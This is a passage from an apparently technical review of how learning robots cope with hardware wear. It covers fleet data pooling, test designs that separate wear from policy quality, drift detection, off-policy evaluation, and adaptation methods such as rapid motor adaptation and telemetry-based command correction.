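| Fleet | Calendar time | Recorded work | Average per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 2 months | about 800,000 grasps | 57,000 to 133,000 grasps |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues (QT-Opt) | 4 months | about 800 hours | about 114 hours |
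| Kalashnikov and colleagues (MT-Opt) | 16 months | nearly 800,000 episodes of about 25 seconds | about 800 hours |
| Herzog and colleagues | 24 months | 9,527 hours | about 414 hours |

The arms in MT-Opt could have collected all their episodes in about five weeks of uninterrupted work. The waste-sorting robots recorded experience for little more than 2% of the 24 months. These figures exclude any movement that didn't enter the training data, so the robots ran for longer than this.

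Even so, an industrial gearbox takes months or years of continuous heavy work to wear out, much longer than a few hundred hours. The fleets therefore provide evidence about fingers, cameras and surroundings, which change quickly, but almost none about what happens when a learning robot's gears wear.

### What pooling does for a worn robot

All four fleets trained one policy on the experience of all their robots. If wᵢ stands for the wear of robot i, and J(π; wᵢ) for the reward that policy π earns on it, then a fleet of N robots that contribute equally trains its policy to maximize

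(1/N) Σᵢ J(π; wᵢ).

Training one policy on data from the whole fleet averages over differences between robots, as domain randomization does, but the differences come from real wear. Engineers don't have to guess how a robot's fingers will deform, because the data already includes deformed fingers. When a newer robot reaches the same condition, the policy has already been trained on it.

How well this works depends on whether the policy can tell the robots apart. Take ten arms and the grips from the first section, where a light grip holds 90% of objects with fresh pads and 50% with worn ones, and a firm grip holds 80% and 75%. A policy that can't detect wear has to choose one grip for all ten arms:

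| Worn arms | Light grip for all | Firm grip for all | Best grip for each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 82% | 79% | 87% |
| 3 of 10 | 78% | 78.5% | 85.5% |

With two worn arms, the shared policy keeps the light grip, and those two arms hold only half of their objects. With three, it switches to the firm grip, and the success rate of each of the seven fresh arms drops by ten points. The policy does better if it can recognize the wear. In the 2016 fleet, the worn grippers looked different in the camera images, so the network may have learned to treat them differently, though nobody tested this. Camera images would not help it recognize a loose gearbox, which looks the same as a tight one.

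Pooling also makes a single robot's decline hard to see. If one of 14 arms drops from an 80% success rate to 75%, the fleet's average falls by 0.36 points. Detecting the drop on that arm takes about 1,100 attempts before it and 1,100 after, as the previous section calculated. Detecting it in the fleet's average would take about 200,000 before and 200,000 after, which together equal half of all the attempts the 2016 fleet made.

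While the policy is improving, wear on one arm can go unnoticed unless the arms are compared with each other. In QT-Opt, additional data raised the success rate by nine percentage points. An arm that lost five points to wear over the same period would still have improved by four, so its own log would show no decline.

Pooling data helps the most worn robot least, because no other robot has been in that condition before. If all the robots in a fleet start work on the same day and wear at the same rate, they all have this problem. A fleet of mixed ages is better prepared because the newer robots can learn from data collected on worn ones.

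### Did the old data do harm?

In these projects, more data kept helping, even though the fleets never discarded old records, which can mislead a learning algorithm (see the third section). When Levine and colleagues trained a network on roughly the first half of their data, it failed in 25% of attempts at emptying a bin, compared with 17.5% when they used all the data. In QT-Opt, training on the first 320,000 grasps gave a success rate of 78%, and training on all 580,000 gave 87%.

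These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because the smaller set in both was the older part of the data. They show that adding newer data helped, but they don't test whether the older data hurt. That would require leaving out the oldest data and keeping the newest, which neither comparison did. In the 2016 project, the later attempts were also more successful and included more steps, so they were probably better training material regardless of age.

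An experiment in MT-Opt comes closer. The researchers taught the arms two new tasks, picking up a cloth and covering an object with it, and collected 11,000 and 3,000 attempts respectively in less than a day. A policy trained without the old data succeeded 33% of the time at picking up the cloth and 5% at covering the object. Adding the old data, which came from other tasks and partly from another lab, raised those rates to 70% and 44%.

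This makes sense if most of what a policy learns has little to do with wear. Old images still show what a carrot looks like and how to reach into the corner of a bin. At the stage these fleets had reached, a lack of data lowered performance by tens of percentage points, while the one published figure for finger wear is 5%. Wear could matter more for a fleet that has enough data and works on the same task for years. The cloth experiment doesn't cover that case, because the arms had no old data on the new tasks that could have become outdated.

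### The fleets of 2026

Newer fleets start from much more capable policies. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train it on large collections of robot data before a fleet begins to practise. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots to improve one such model on eight tasks. The tasks included restocking groceries and brewing tea, which took three to five minutes per attempt. The average success rate reached 95%.

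The learning algorithm used both a fixed store of earlier data and the fleet's new experience, so this fleet also kept its old records. Wang and colleagues motivate the method with a kind of drift: robots in use keep meeting new objects, tasks and users. But they write that the procedure typically needs only a few hours of real-world interaction. That is too short for a gearbox to wear, though motors can heat up.

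*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a much larger fleet of up to 96 robots. Its method is closer to selective imitation than to standard reinforcement learning. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches for similar moments in successful attempts, including those by other robots, and the policy then trains more often on what the robots did at those moments. People still label each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

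On a phone-packaging task, training with all 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 trials on two robots that had not contributed any training data. In Physical Atari, policies trained on one robot did worse on a second one in every game. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the high success rates on unfamiliar robots are consistent with pooling making a policy less dependent on one body.

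Unlike the older fleets, this one discards old experience by training on a rolling window of recent successful attempts. The stated purpose is to limit how much history the software has to store and search, but the window would also remove records from before the robots became worn.

The fleet of 96 robots had a local fault every 22 minutes on average, or about one per robot every 35 hours. Faults took up 1.3% of total robot time, or roughly 27 minutes each. A large fleet can therefore keep learning while individual robots drop out, but these figures don't measure whether the robots that kept working got worse.

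Both 2026 projects mainly report success rates at the end of training, not weeks later. Faster learning has made the experiments shorter, so they reveal less about wear. It could also make wear easier to handle, though neither project's main results test this. If a fleet can improve a policy within hours, retraining might keep up with finger pads that last for days or weeks, provided the new data include enough attempts with worn pads.

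## How can a worn robot be told from a worse policy?

Suppose an engineer tests policy A in March and policy B in May on the same robot, and B succeeds less often. B may be the worse policy, or the robot may have worn in between. If J(π, w) is the success rate of policy π on a robot in condition w, the measured difference is

J(B, May) − J(A, March) = [J(B, May) − J(A, May)] + [J(A, May) − J(A, March)].

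The first bracket compares the two policies on the same worn robot. The second is the drop in policy A's performance after two months of change. The two tests give only the sum of these brackets. Ibarz and colleagues raise this problem after describing how finger wear affected their best grasping policy, and suggest A/B testing as a remedy.

### A two-armed robot that got worse within weeks

Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared five methods of training a two-armed robot from human demonstrations. In one task, the robot had to open a pot, put in the vegetable named in an instruction, and close the pot. The paper's website reports that the policies succeeded more than 90% of the time early in the project, but all methods did much worse when the researchers repeated the tests weeks later. The researchers attribute the drop to shifted wrist cameras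 and slight wear in a few joints. The same problem arises when testing policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The paper's scores give a rough idea of the drop. The best policy completed the task in 6 of 24 attempts. Half of the attempts had unfamiliar bowls on the table as a distraction, but even if all six successes came from the other 12, the policy succeeded in only half of those. A policy that still succeeded 90% of the time would do that badly in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. The comparison is not exact, because the 90% may come from an earlier version of the policy.

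The robot moved towards the right vegetable in 19 attempts but grasped it in only 10. A tilted camera or a loose joint could cause this. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) cites the case as evidence of joint wear and leaves out the cameras. The original account names both causes but gives no measurement that separates them, so it is weak evidence about wear alone.

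Kim and colleagues tested all five methods in the same period so that each faced the same drift. This makes the ranking fairer, but it might have been different on a fresh robot. For example, a policy's performance drops more when the wrist cameras shift if it relies heavily on them.

### Alternating the policies

Testing two policies in the same period helps only if the engineer alternates between them. Suppose policies A and B are equally good, and wear lowers the success rate of both by five points every 800 attempts. If the engineer runs A 1,000 times and then B 1,000 times, B will appear about six points worse. If the engineer switches policies after every attempt, the difference due to wear is less than a hundredth of a point.

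*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a blind, interleaved test on a two-armed robot. The researchers set up a scene, ran every policy on it in random order, and only then moved to the next scene. The operator did not know which policy was running. This spreads wear, changes in lighting and the operator's fatigue about equally across the policies. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) also recommends blind, interleaved tests, and adds that researchers should define success in detail beforehand, because otherwise their standard for a successful grasp can shift while the robot is also changing.

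*RoboArena* (2025) extends blind comparisons to many institutions, which choose their own tasks and scenes. Evaluators compare policies in pairs, so a worn robot at one site should not bias the comparison as long as both policies in a pair run on it.

Interleaving two policies, A and B, on the same robot can miss differences in how much wear they cause. If B squeezes harder and wears out the finger pads, A has to use the same worn pads on its next turn. The test then measures which policy works better on the robot as it is, but not the damage B does.

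### Reference policies and rotation

Engineers often cannot alternate trials of two policies because the older policy's test is already over. A saved, unchanging policy run in both tests can then serve as a reference. Suppose policy A scored 82% in March and policy B scored 80% in May, while the reference fell from 80% to 75%. A beat the reference by two points and B beat it by five, so B is probably the better policy by three points.

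This correction works only if wear lowers every policy's success rate by the same amount. In the first section's example, worn pads lowered the light grip's success rate by 40 points and the firm grip's by only five. A light-grip reference policy would therefore make any firm-grip policy look far better than it is. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping several reference policies that handle objects differently. The correction also combines four measured success rates instead of two, so it takes about four times as many attempts in total to reach the same precision as an interleaved test.

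A reference policy should run at the same joint temperature each time, since the effects of heat can be mistaken for wear. Sagar and Senanayake tested one unchanged policy on a low-cost arm that had to lift an object. It succeeded in all 20 attempts when the arm was cool, in 15 of 20 when the shoulder joint was above 50 °C, and in 14 of 20 when the wrist was hot too.

Engineers with several robots can also rotate the policies among them. In this invented example, policies A and B are equally good, robot 2 starts ten points worse than robot 1, and both robots lose two points a week.

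| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | A: 80% | B: 70% |
| Week 2 | B: 78% | A: 68% |

Policy B looks ten points worse after one week, but once the policies swap robots, both average 74%. To find out which policy causes more wear, the engineer would instead leave each policy on its own group of robots for months, then run the same reference policy on all the robots.

### How many attempts does a test need?

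The earlier estimate of about 1,100 attempts for detecting a fall from 80% to 75% comes from a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, the number of attempts needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false findings and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Larger falls need far fewer attempts:

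| Fall in success rate | Attempts in each condition |
|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 40% | about 20 |

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that practical constraints often limit robot evaluations to 10–60 trials. Tests of that size can detect a broken robot but will usually miss a worn finger pad.

Wear during the larger test can lower performance by more than the difference the engineer is looking for. A robot that loses five points per 800 attempts would lose almost 14 over 2,180 attempts. Interleaving two policies keeps the comparison between them fair despite this wear. It cannot help compare the same robot before and after wear, because the engineer cannot switch back in May to the gearbox as it was in March.

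Comparing two policies takes fewer attempts if both run from the same starting positions, because some positions are hard for any policy. If the outcomes within each pair have a correlation of 0.5, about 550 pairs are enough.

Stopping a comparison early saves more trials when the difference between policies is large. But an engineer who checks an ordinary test after every trial and stops at the first significant result will report false differences far more than 5% of the time. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks policies with a sequential test that remains valid whenever the engineer stops, and gives more trials to policies that are hard to tell apart. On a robot that wears, those extra trials should alternate between the policies so that one isn't tested on a more worn machine than the other.

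### False alarms and late alarms

A deployed robot produces a result with every attempt, so its owner can watch for a decline without scheduling a test. One standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score S. To detect a fall from 80% to 75%, the software updates the score after each attempt:

S ← max(0, S + x), where x = ln(0.25/0.20) ≈ 0.223 after a failure and x = ln(0.75/0.80) ≈ −0.065 after a success.

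At 80% success the score tends to drift down towards zero, and at 75% it tends to rise. The software raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. These approximate figures assume that the success rate falls suddenly:

| Threshold | Average attempts between false alarms | Average delay after a real fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,600 | 290 attempts |
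| 4 | 8,000 | 430 attempts |
| 5 | 23,000 | 560 attempts |
| 6 | 64,000 | 690 attempts |

Each step up in the threshold roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds only about 130 attempts to the delay, so a high threshold makes sense for a single robot. In a fleet of 100 robots with a separate score for each, a threshold of 5 would still produce a false alarm about every four hours if each robot makes one attempt a minute. The delays are shorter than the sample sizes above partly because the method treats the original 80% as known. The alarm comes later when wear is gradual.

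Some faults must be detected without waiting for hundreds of attempts. *Physical AI* discusses monitors that compare expected and measured forces during a task. These monitors must account for what the robot is doing, because resistance is normal when it tightens a cap but may signal a fault before the threads engage. Waiting for a second reading or a second sensor reduces false alarms, but the alarm may then come too late to keep a fragile vial from breaking. *Physical AI* therefore recommends measuring missed failures, false stops per operating hour and the time from the first detectable deviation to the protective response.

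*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents monitors that check for erratic behaviour and a lack of progress, and need no examples of failure. They can stop a bad attempt, but an alarm does not show whether the policy or the hardware is at fault.

### Why old logs mislead

Physical tests are slow, so engineers want to estimate a new policy's performance from existing logs, which is called off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did. If the old policy used a firm grip 10% of the time and the new one always does, each firm grasp in the log gets a weight of ten and each light grasp gets a weight of zero.

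On a robot that wears, the result describes an average of its past conditions. Using only recent logs helps, but not if the new policy will wear the robot at a different rate. The imaginary robot from the second section at first earns 10 a day for running, but that reward falls by 1% with each day it runs. If it ran on only one day in ten, its logs show a decline of about 0.1% a day. Extending that trend by 100 days predicts a reward of about 9.0 for running. If the robot instead runs every day for those 100 days, the reward falls to about 3.7.

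Chandak and colleagues designed a method called OPEN for this problem. It works in four steps:

1. For each past episode, importance sampling estimates how well the new policy would have performed.
2. A second weighting corrects for the wear. It gives more weight to episodes in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would, and looks at performance in the episode that followed. In the example, it concentrates on what happened after days of running.
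3. A regression learns how performance in one episode predicts performance in the next.
4. The method applies that relationship repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

The performance estimates used in the third step are noisy, and in an ordinary regression, noise in the input pulls the slope towards zero. If the noise is as large as the signal, the estimated slope is only half the true one, which understates how strongly one episode predicts the next. To correct this, OPEN first predicts each episode's performance from the estimate for the episode before, and uses this smoother prediction as the input. The earlier estimate can serve as what statisticians call an instrument because it is related to the robot's current performance but uncorrelated with the noise in the current estimate.

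The method rests on three assumptions. The first is that performance may change but the way it changes stays fixed, and that a policy's current performance is enough to predict its next performance under any given behaviour. The second is that the old policies had a reasonable chance of taking every action the new one is likely to take. The third is that performance estimates from consecutive episodes are correlated. Chandak and colleagues prove that if the relationships in the regression are also linear, the estimated relationship converges to the true one as the data grow.

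All four tests of OPEN were simulations: the walking and running robot, a car whose engine weakened faster when driven harder, diabetes treatment, and air ambulances that slowed down with use. A method that ignored change worked well in stationary conditions, but its error grew the faster conditions changed. A method that allowed only for outside causes of change followed the trend better, and OPEN often did better still, though OPEN's predictions sometimes varied widely when conditions changed fast.

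The first assumption is doubtful for a real robot. An arm that succeeds 75% of the time because its pads are worn will probably get worse, while one that does so because its camera slipped once may stay at 75%. Chandak and colleagues allow the forecast to use several past episodes, which could help separate these cases, but a repair would still break the pattern the forecast relies on.

The second assumption may be harder to meet. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value leaves no record of how other actions would have turned out. Even when the old policy varies its actions, the weights multiply over an episode. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of 100 logged actions, that episode gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, and can dominate the estimate. For now, old logs are more useful for ruling out poor policies than for replacing a physical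 test.

### Repair or retrain?

Once a test shows that performance has fallen, the engineer has to decide what to fix. *Physical AI* gives two examples. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration. Repeated failures on a new type of bottle cap, which the robot sees correctly, may require more demonstrations or a revised policy. Retraining after every failure could teach the policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine, and that compensation would cause errors once someone tightened the mount.

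*Physical AI* lists the records a robot should keep. The right-hand column adds examples of how an engineer could use them.

| Record | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software configuration, including repairs | A drop that began with a new gripper or software version from one that built up slowly |
| Observations, such as camera images | A camera that moved from an object the robot has never seen |
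| Intended action and measured response | A policy that chose the wrong movement from a joint that did not carry it out |
| Human interventions | A fault that someone corrected by hand from a real recovery by the policy |
| Verified outcome | A failed grasp from a successful one that the robot's own sensors misjudged |

The records need synchronized timestamps. A stopped finger might have hit an object, reached its motor current limit, overheated or lost its connection. An engineer can tell these causes apart only by comparing images, currents, temperatures and commands from the same moment.

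For a fleet, *Physical AI* recommends giving a new policy to a few robots first and keeping the previous version on others for comparison. If both groups get worse, the cause is probably something they share, such as worn parts or a new product. If only the updated robots get worse, the update is more likely to be the cause, provided the groups are similar in age and hardware. Engineers should also report results separately for each hardware version, because the fleet average can improve even when performance declines on one type of gripper.

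A few simple checks could have separated the two suspected causes of the two-armed robot's trouble with the pot. The researchers could have moved each arm to a saved position and compared the wrist camera's view of a fixed marker with an old image. A shifted marker alone would not identify the cause, because a loose joint also moves the camera. They could have measured the wrist's position externally to check whether the arm had reached the right place. They could then have realigned the cameras and rerun a saved policy before replacing any joints or collecting new demonstrations.

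## Can a policy that no longer learns cope with wear?

A frozen policy can cope with some wear if its designers prepare it in advance. It can still act differently on a worn robot if its inputs reflect the wear. The designers' three main options are to train one policy to tolerate every condition they expect, let the policy infer the robot's condition from its recent movements, or measure the condition with sensors.

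### One policy for every condition

The most cautious way to tolerate everything is the *robust MDP*. It replaces the single dynamics P of an ordinary MDP with an *uncertainty set*, which contains every version of the dynamics that the robot might face. The policy maximizes its reward in the worst case:

J(π) = min over P in the set of E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ].

Domain randomization instead maximizes the average reward across the conditions that the simulator draws at random during training.

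Both methods can be overcautious. In the gripping example from the first section, the worst case is worn pads, when the light grip holds 50% of objects and the firm grip holds 75%. A robust policy therefore always grips firmly, even if the pads are almost always fresh. With fresh pads, the firm grip's success rate is ten percentage points lower than the light grip's.

With domain randomization, the choice of grip depends on the share of training episodes with worn pads. The firm grip becomes the better choice once that share reaches about 30%, as with the ten arms that shared one policy in the fifth section. A designer who simulates worn pads in half of the episodes to be safe ends up with the same policy as the worst-case method.

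The robust MDP is also cautious because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe it, it assumes the most harmful dynamics in the set separately at each step. The policy must therefore handle a gearbox that is stiff at one moment and loose at the next, although a real gearbox barely changes during a task. They note that the solutions tend to be overly conservative and point to "soft-robust" versions that are less so.

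Neither objective covers conditions outside the chosen range. If the designer varies motor strength between 90% and 110% of normal, nothing in training prepares the policy for a motor that has lost 20% of its strength. A wider range would include that motor, but the policy would have to compromise between more conditions. Wider ranges also slowed learning in the simulated tests described earlier.

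### Inferring the change from half a second of motion

A policy that can recognize the robot's condition doesn't need to compromise as much. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, introduced a widely copied way to do this, called rapid motor adaptation. When a robot commands a joint to move, the actual movement differs from the command in a way that depends on friction, load and motor strength. The robot can therefore estimate their effect from its own recent motion. Training takes place in simulation and has two stages:

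1. The simulator draws random values for the friction, the load and its position, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground, 17 numbers in all. One network compresses them into eight numbers, called z. The policy receives z along with the robot's joint positions, velocities and other readings. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
2. A real robot can't measure the 17 numbers, so another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator knows the true z, so this is ordinary supervised learning that minimizes ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate. During this stage the robot walks with the module's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data include stumbles as well as good walking.

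The first stage used 1.2 billion simulated steps. At 100 steps a second, a real robot would have to walk continuously for about 139 days to collect as many.

Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, with conditions that changed about once a second and sometimes went slightly beyond the training ranges.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the true z | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
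| Domain randomization | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical values instead of z | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the module switched off | 52.1% |

A policy that tolerated every condition without recognizing it scored about 14 points lower, and the adaptation module recovered most of that loss. Estimating the physical values worked less well than estimating z. Several physical values can affect motion in the same way, which makes them hard to separate, whereas z only has to lead to the right action.

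This helps with wear. As the second section described, a cold gearbox and a worn one can have similar friction. A policy doesn't need to distinguish between them if both require the same action, although the engineer still needs to know which it is before ordering a new gearbox.

The policy then ran on a real 12 kg four-legged robot without further training. The robot carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate. With the adaptation module switched off, it rarely fell under heavy loads but stopped moving forward. With the module on, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet in 90% of runs. In one of these runs, the estimate of z changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed as long as the surface was slippery.

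Kumar and colleagues name wear as one reason for adaptation, but their hardware tests varied the load and the ground rather than the robot's age. Their training ranges suggest the policy could handle worn feet on most floors, since the friction coefficient varied from 0.05 to 4.5, but only a small loss of motor strength, which varied by 10% in either direction.

### Models that adapt and then reset

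An earlier method adapts a model of the dynamics rather than the policy's inputs. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. A planner uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

Before each decision, the software adjusts the network's parameters θ to fit the last M steps:

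θ′ = θ + ψ ∇ (1/M) Σ log p(s′ | s, a; θ).

The sum covers those M steps, and ψ sets the size of the adjustment. Training selects the θ that best predicts the following steps after this adjustment, rather than the θ that predicts best without it, so the network learns to be easy to correct. This is called *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn.

After each decision, the parameters return to θ. The method is a borderline case for this section because the network does change, though only for one decision at a time. The reset prevents a bad adjustment from doing lasting damage, but it also means that no information about the robot's wear accumulates. Even if a joint has been loose for a month, this must be inferred again at every step.

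Nagabandi and colleagues tested the method on a small six-legged robot, which they chose partly because its parts deteriorate over time. They recorded about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces. On those surfaces, the robot followed paths about as well with the adapting model as with an ordinary one. The adapting model worked much better than the ordinary one when the robot lost a leg, climbed a slope, pulled a load or received wrong readings of its own pose, none of which had occurred in training.

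Adjusting the ordinary model in the same way before each decision helped much less, because that model hadn't been trained to be easy to correct. So the benefit came from preparing the network for adjustment, not just from using recent data.

### Longer memories and corrected motors

Later research applied rapid motor adaptation to other robots. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) used about two seconds of motion instead of half a second. *DexFormer* (2026) lists further versions for robot arms and for rotating objects in the hand. Its own method drops the separate adaptation module and feeds recent history directly into one policy, which learns to control many different robot hands.

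Studies differ on how much history a policy needs. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a network with a window of 20 steps identified changing body parameters within 0.4 seconds, and much longer windows brought little improvement or made the estimates worse. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, found that several seconds of history helped. Their policy has to control bodies of very different shapes, including some with wheels, so it probably needs more time to identify the body it is controlling.

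Liu and colleagues trained the policy on randomly generated robots and kept its memory after a fall, so it could try a different way of walking on the next attempt. In simulation, it scored 0.96 out of 1 on ten commercial robots that it had never controlled, compared with 0.99 for policies trained on each robot separately. A policy that received a description of each body but had a short memory scored 0.78. Liu and colleagues add that such descriptions become inaccurate as a robot wears.

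On real robots, their policy continued on three legs when a knee was locked, and began to step when its wheels were locked. Such sudden, drastic changes show up in the robot's motion almost at once. The policy's memory spans at most about 18 seconds, which is long enough to detect a locked knee, but an arm that makes one grasp a minute wouldn't finish a single grasp in that time. In the first section's example, it took five grasps to raise the probability of worn pads from 10% to 81%.

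*TAM* (Son, Shkurti and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and corrects the motor torques at a lower level of control. It compares the torque the arm used for a recent movement with the torque an ideal arm would have needed. If the real arm used 6 units for a movement that should take 5, the next similar movement probably needs an extra unit too. One network summarizes 12 seconds of these comparisons about five times a second, and another uses the summary to correct the torques 1,000 times a second. Both networks learned entirely in simulation, with random friction, loads and other differences from the ideal arm.

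They tested the method on a real seven-joint arm. The table shows the success rates of a box-pushing policy trained by reinforcement learning and a cube-flipping policy trained from demonstrations.

| Method | Pushing a box (21 trials) | Flipping a cube (50 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 47.6% | 50% |
| Estimating the arm's physical values | 57.1% | 34% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 52.4% | – |
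| Torque correction | 76.2% | 72% |

In box pushing, torque correction and no correction differed by only six successes, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The gain on the cube is more certain. The test also shows that adaptation can hurt performance, because estimating the arm's physical values made the flips less successful. The researchers think this was because the arm's motion during the flip depended on contact with the cube as well as on the arm itself.

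Their own method can make the same mistake if the contact differs too much from the contact it was trained on. For example, an arm pushing against a stuck drawer moves less than commanded, and so does an arm with a stiff joint.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on wear, the researchers attached a hidden 1 kg weight to the hand and measured how far the hand strayed from its path. The average error was 6.04 cm without correction. It fell to 2.35 cm when the correction started from nothing, and to 1.29 cm when the correction kept what it had inferred during the previous task. Wear also persists from one task to the next, so a system that clears its memory before every task loses useful evidence.

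None of these experiments used a robot that had worn out in service. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) comes closest, as it cut, burned and repaired a soft robotic wrist. After adaptation, its model's prediction errors were on average 49% lower than those of models trained on the wrist in a different condition. The method also had to adapt to parts repaired with glue, because they didn't behave like undamaged ones. The damage was real and lasting, but the researchers inflicted it deliberately, and the 49% figure doesn't measure success at a task.

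### Correcting commands with telemetry

Many motors already report their temperature, current and supply voltage, and engineers mostly use these readings for logs and safety limits. In September 2026, Sagar and Senanayake introduced Telemetry-Aware Action Rectification, or TeAR, which uses them to correct the commands of a frozen policy. In their simulated tests, each command consists of seven numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the hand, three rotate it and one controls the gripper. The correction works as follows:

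1. The policy proposes a command a, and the software reads the telemetry for each joint.
2. A gate g decides how much correction to allow. It is 0 when the temperature is at most 42 °C and the current and voltage are normal. As the temperature rises to 55 °C, the gate opens smoothly to 1. High current or low voltage can also open it.
3. A small neural network receives the command, the telemetry and the robot's state. For each number in the command it produces a gain, γ = 1 + 0.75 g tanh u, and an offset, δ = 0.30 g tanh v, where u and v are the network's outputs.
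4. The robot receives γa + δ, cut off at −1 and 1.

When all readings are normal, g = 0, so the gain is 1, the offset is 0, and the command passes through unchanged whatever the network has learned. At 48.5 °C the gate is half open (g = 0.5), so a command of 0.4 can change by at most 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.30) = 0.3.

The network learns from recorded demonstrations and an assumed model of how the motors weaken. In this model, a joint keeps its full capacity up to 43 °C and then loses it linearly until 5% remains at 75 °C. Similar linear functions describe the effects of current and voltage. The product of the three values is the remaining capacity ρ, and the network learns to output a/ρ, again limited to the range −1 to 1.

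At 59 °C, for example, the model gives ρ = 0.525. Raising a command of 0.4 to 0.4/0.525 ≈ 0.76 restores the intended movement. A command of 0.8 would have to become 1.52, but the limit is 1, so the robot carries out only 0.525. Because of this *saturation*, a correction can fully restore the intended movement only when the motor has enough spare capacity.

### How well the correction works

Sagar and Senanayake tested the method in simulation on 18 combinations of a policy and a task, under seven kinds of stress. Most of the policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, and a few by reinforcement learning from stored data. The average success rate under stress rose in every combination, by 4.3 to 44.8 percentage points. But one policy's success rate at lifting a cube rose from 40% to 65% with hot motors and fell from 45% to 40% with low voltage.

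Under severe current stress, the seven policies succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts without correction and 0% to 3% with it on the tasks of placing a can and fitting a square nut. The model left so little capacity that even a saturated command, the largest permitted, probably had too little effect.

They also compared TeAR with other methods on one policy. The figures are changes in the policy's average success rate under stress, with the standard deviation across three sets of test episodes.

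| Method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.0 ± 3.1 |
| A version of rapid motor adaptation | −4.3 ± 2.6 |
| Adaptive control | +15.5 ± 5.3 |
| TeAR | +18.3 ± 2.9 |

Adaptive control, an older family of methods, compares the actual response with the commanded one and adjusts the commands to reduce the difference. Here it did almost as well as TeAR without telemetry, although the simulator gave it more exact feedback than a real robot would have. So a robot that can measure its own movements precisely may need telemetry less. The poor result for rapid motor adaptation comes from testing one version of it on one arm policy, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results on walking robots.

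These tests used the same assumed model to weaken the motors and to train the correction. Real motors won't follow the model exactly, so the researchers also tested TeAR with eight other sets of curves. They compared it with direct inversion, which divides each command by the capacity the original model predicts.

| Method | Success rate when the assumed model was wrong |
|---|---|
| No correction | 25.6% |
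| TeAR trained on 64 random models | 28.7% |
| Direct inversion | 30.6% |
| TeAR | 31.8% |

TeAR's advantage is 6.2 points over no correction (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 11.2) and 1.2 points over simple division (−3.3 to 6.1). Both intervals include zero. They are wide, despite 1,920 attempts per method, because there were only eight sets of curves and the benefit varied between them. Training on many random models, the usual remedy for an uncertain model, didn't help here.

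A better remedy might be to measure the motors. *NeuralActuator* (2026) describes a learned motor model that researchers recalibrated on the robot with 12 recorded movements and just under six minutes of training. Sagar and Senanayake note that measured capacity curves could replace their assumed ones, but they haven't tested this.

They did test the method on the heated, low-cost arm from the previous section. The correction raised the number of successes in 20 attempts from 15 to 17 when the shoulder joint was hot, and from 14 to 17 when the wrist was hot too. If the correction had no effect, a combined difference of at least five successes in 40 attempts, in either direction, would still appear about one time in five.

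The effect tested on hardware is also reversible, since a hot motor recovers when it rests. *AutoEval* dealt with heat by giving its robot arm regular breaks. A correction is more useful when the robot can't stop, but it may make the heating worse. If a larger command draws 10% more current, the windings produce 21% more heat, because heat rises with the square of the current. An engineer who adds such a correction should therefore also set a temperature at which the robot rests.

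Low voltage may also be temporary. Charging solves the problem if the battery is running down, while a loose connector needs repair. Sagar and Senanayake tested the effects of voltage and current only in simulation.

### Telling the policy which joints are weak

Scaling up the commands to a weak joint works only while that joint has capacity to spare. Sometimes the robot can use its other joints instead. A seven-joint arm, for example, has one more joint than it needs to place its hand at a given position and angle, so it can often reach the same pose in several ways.

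The method in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (October 2026) gives the policy the information it needs to cope with wear. The simulator multiplies each joint's command by a health value h between 0 and 1. A network called HealthNet estimates h for every joint from the last ten steps of observations and actions. The policy receives these estimates as extra inputs and learns to move with weak joints.

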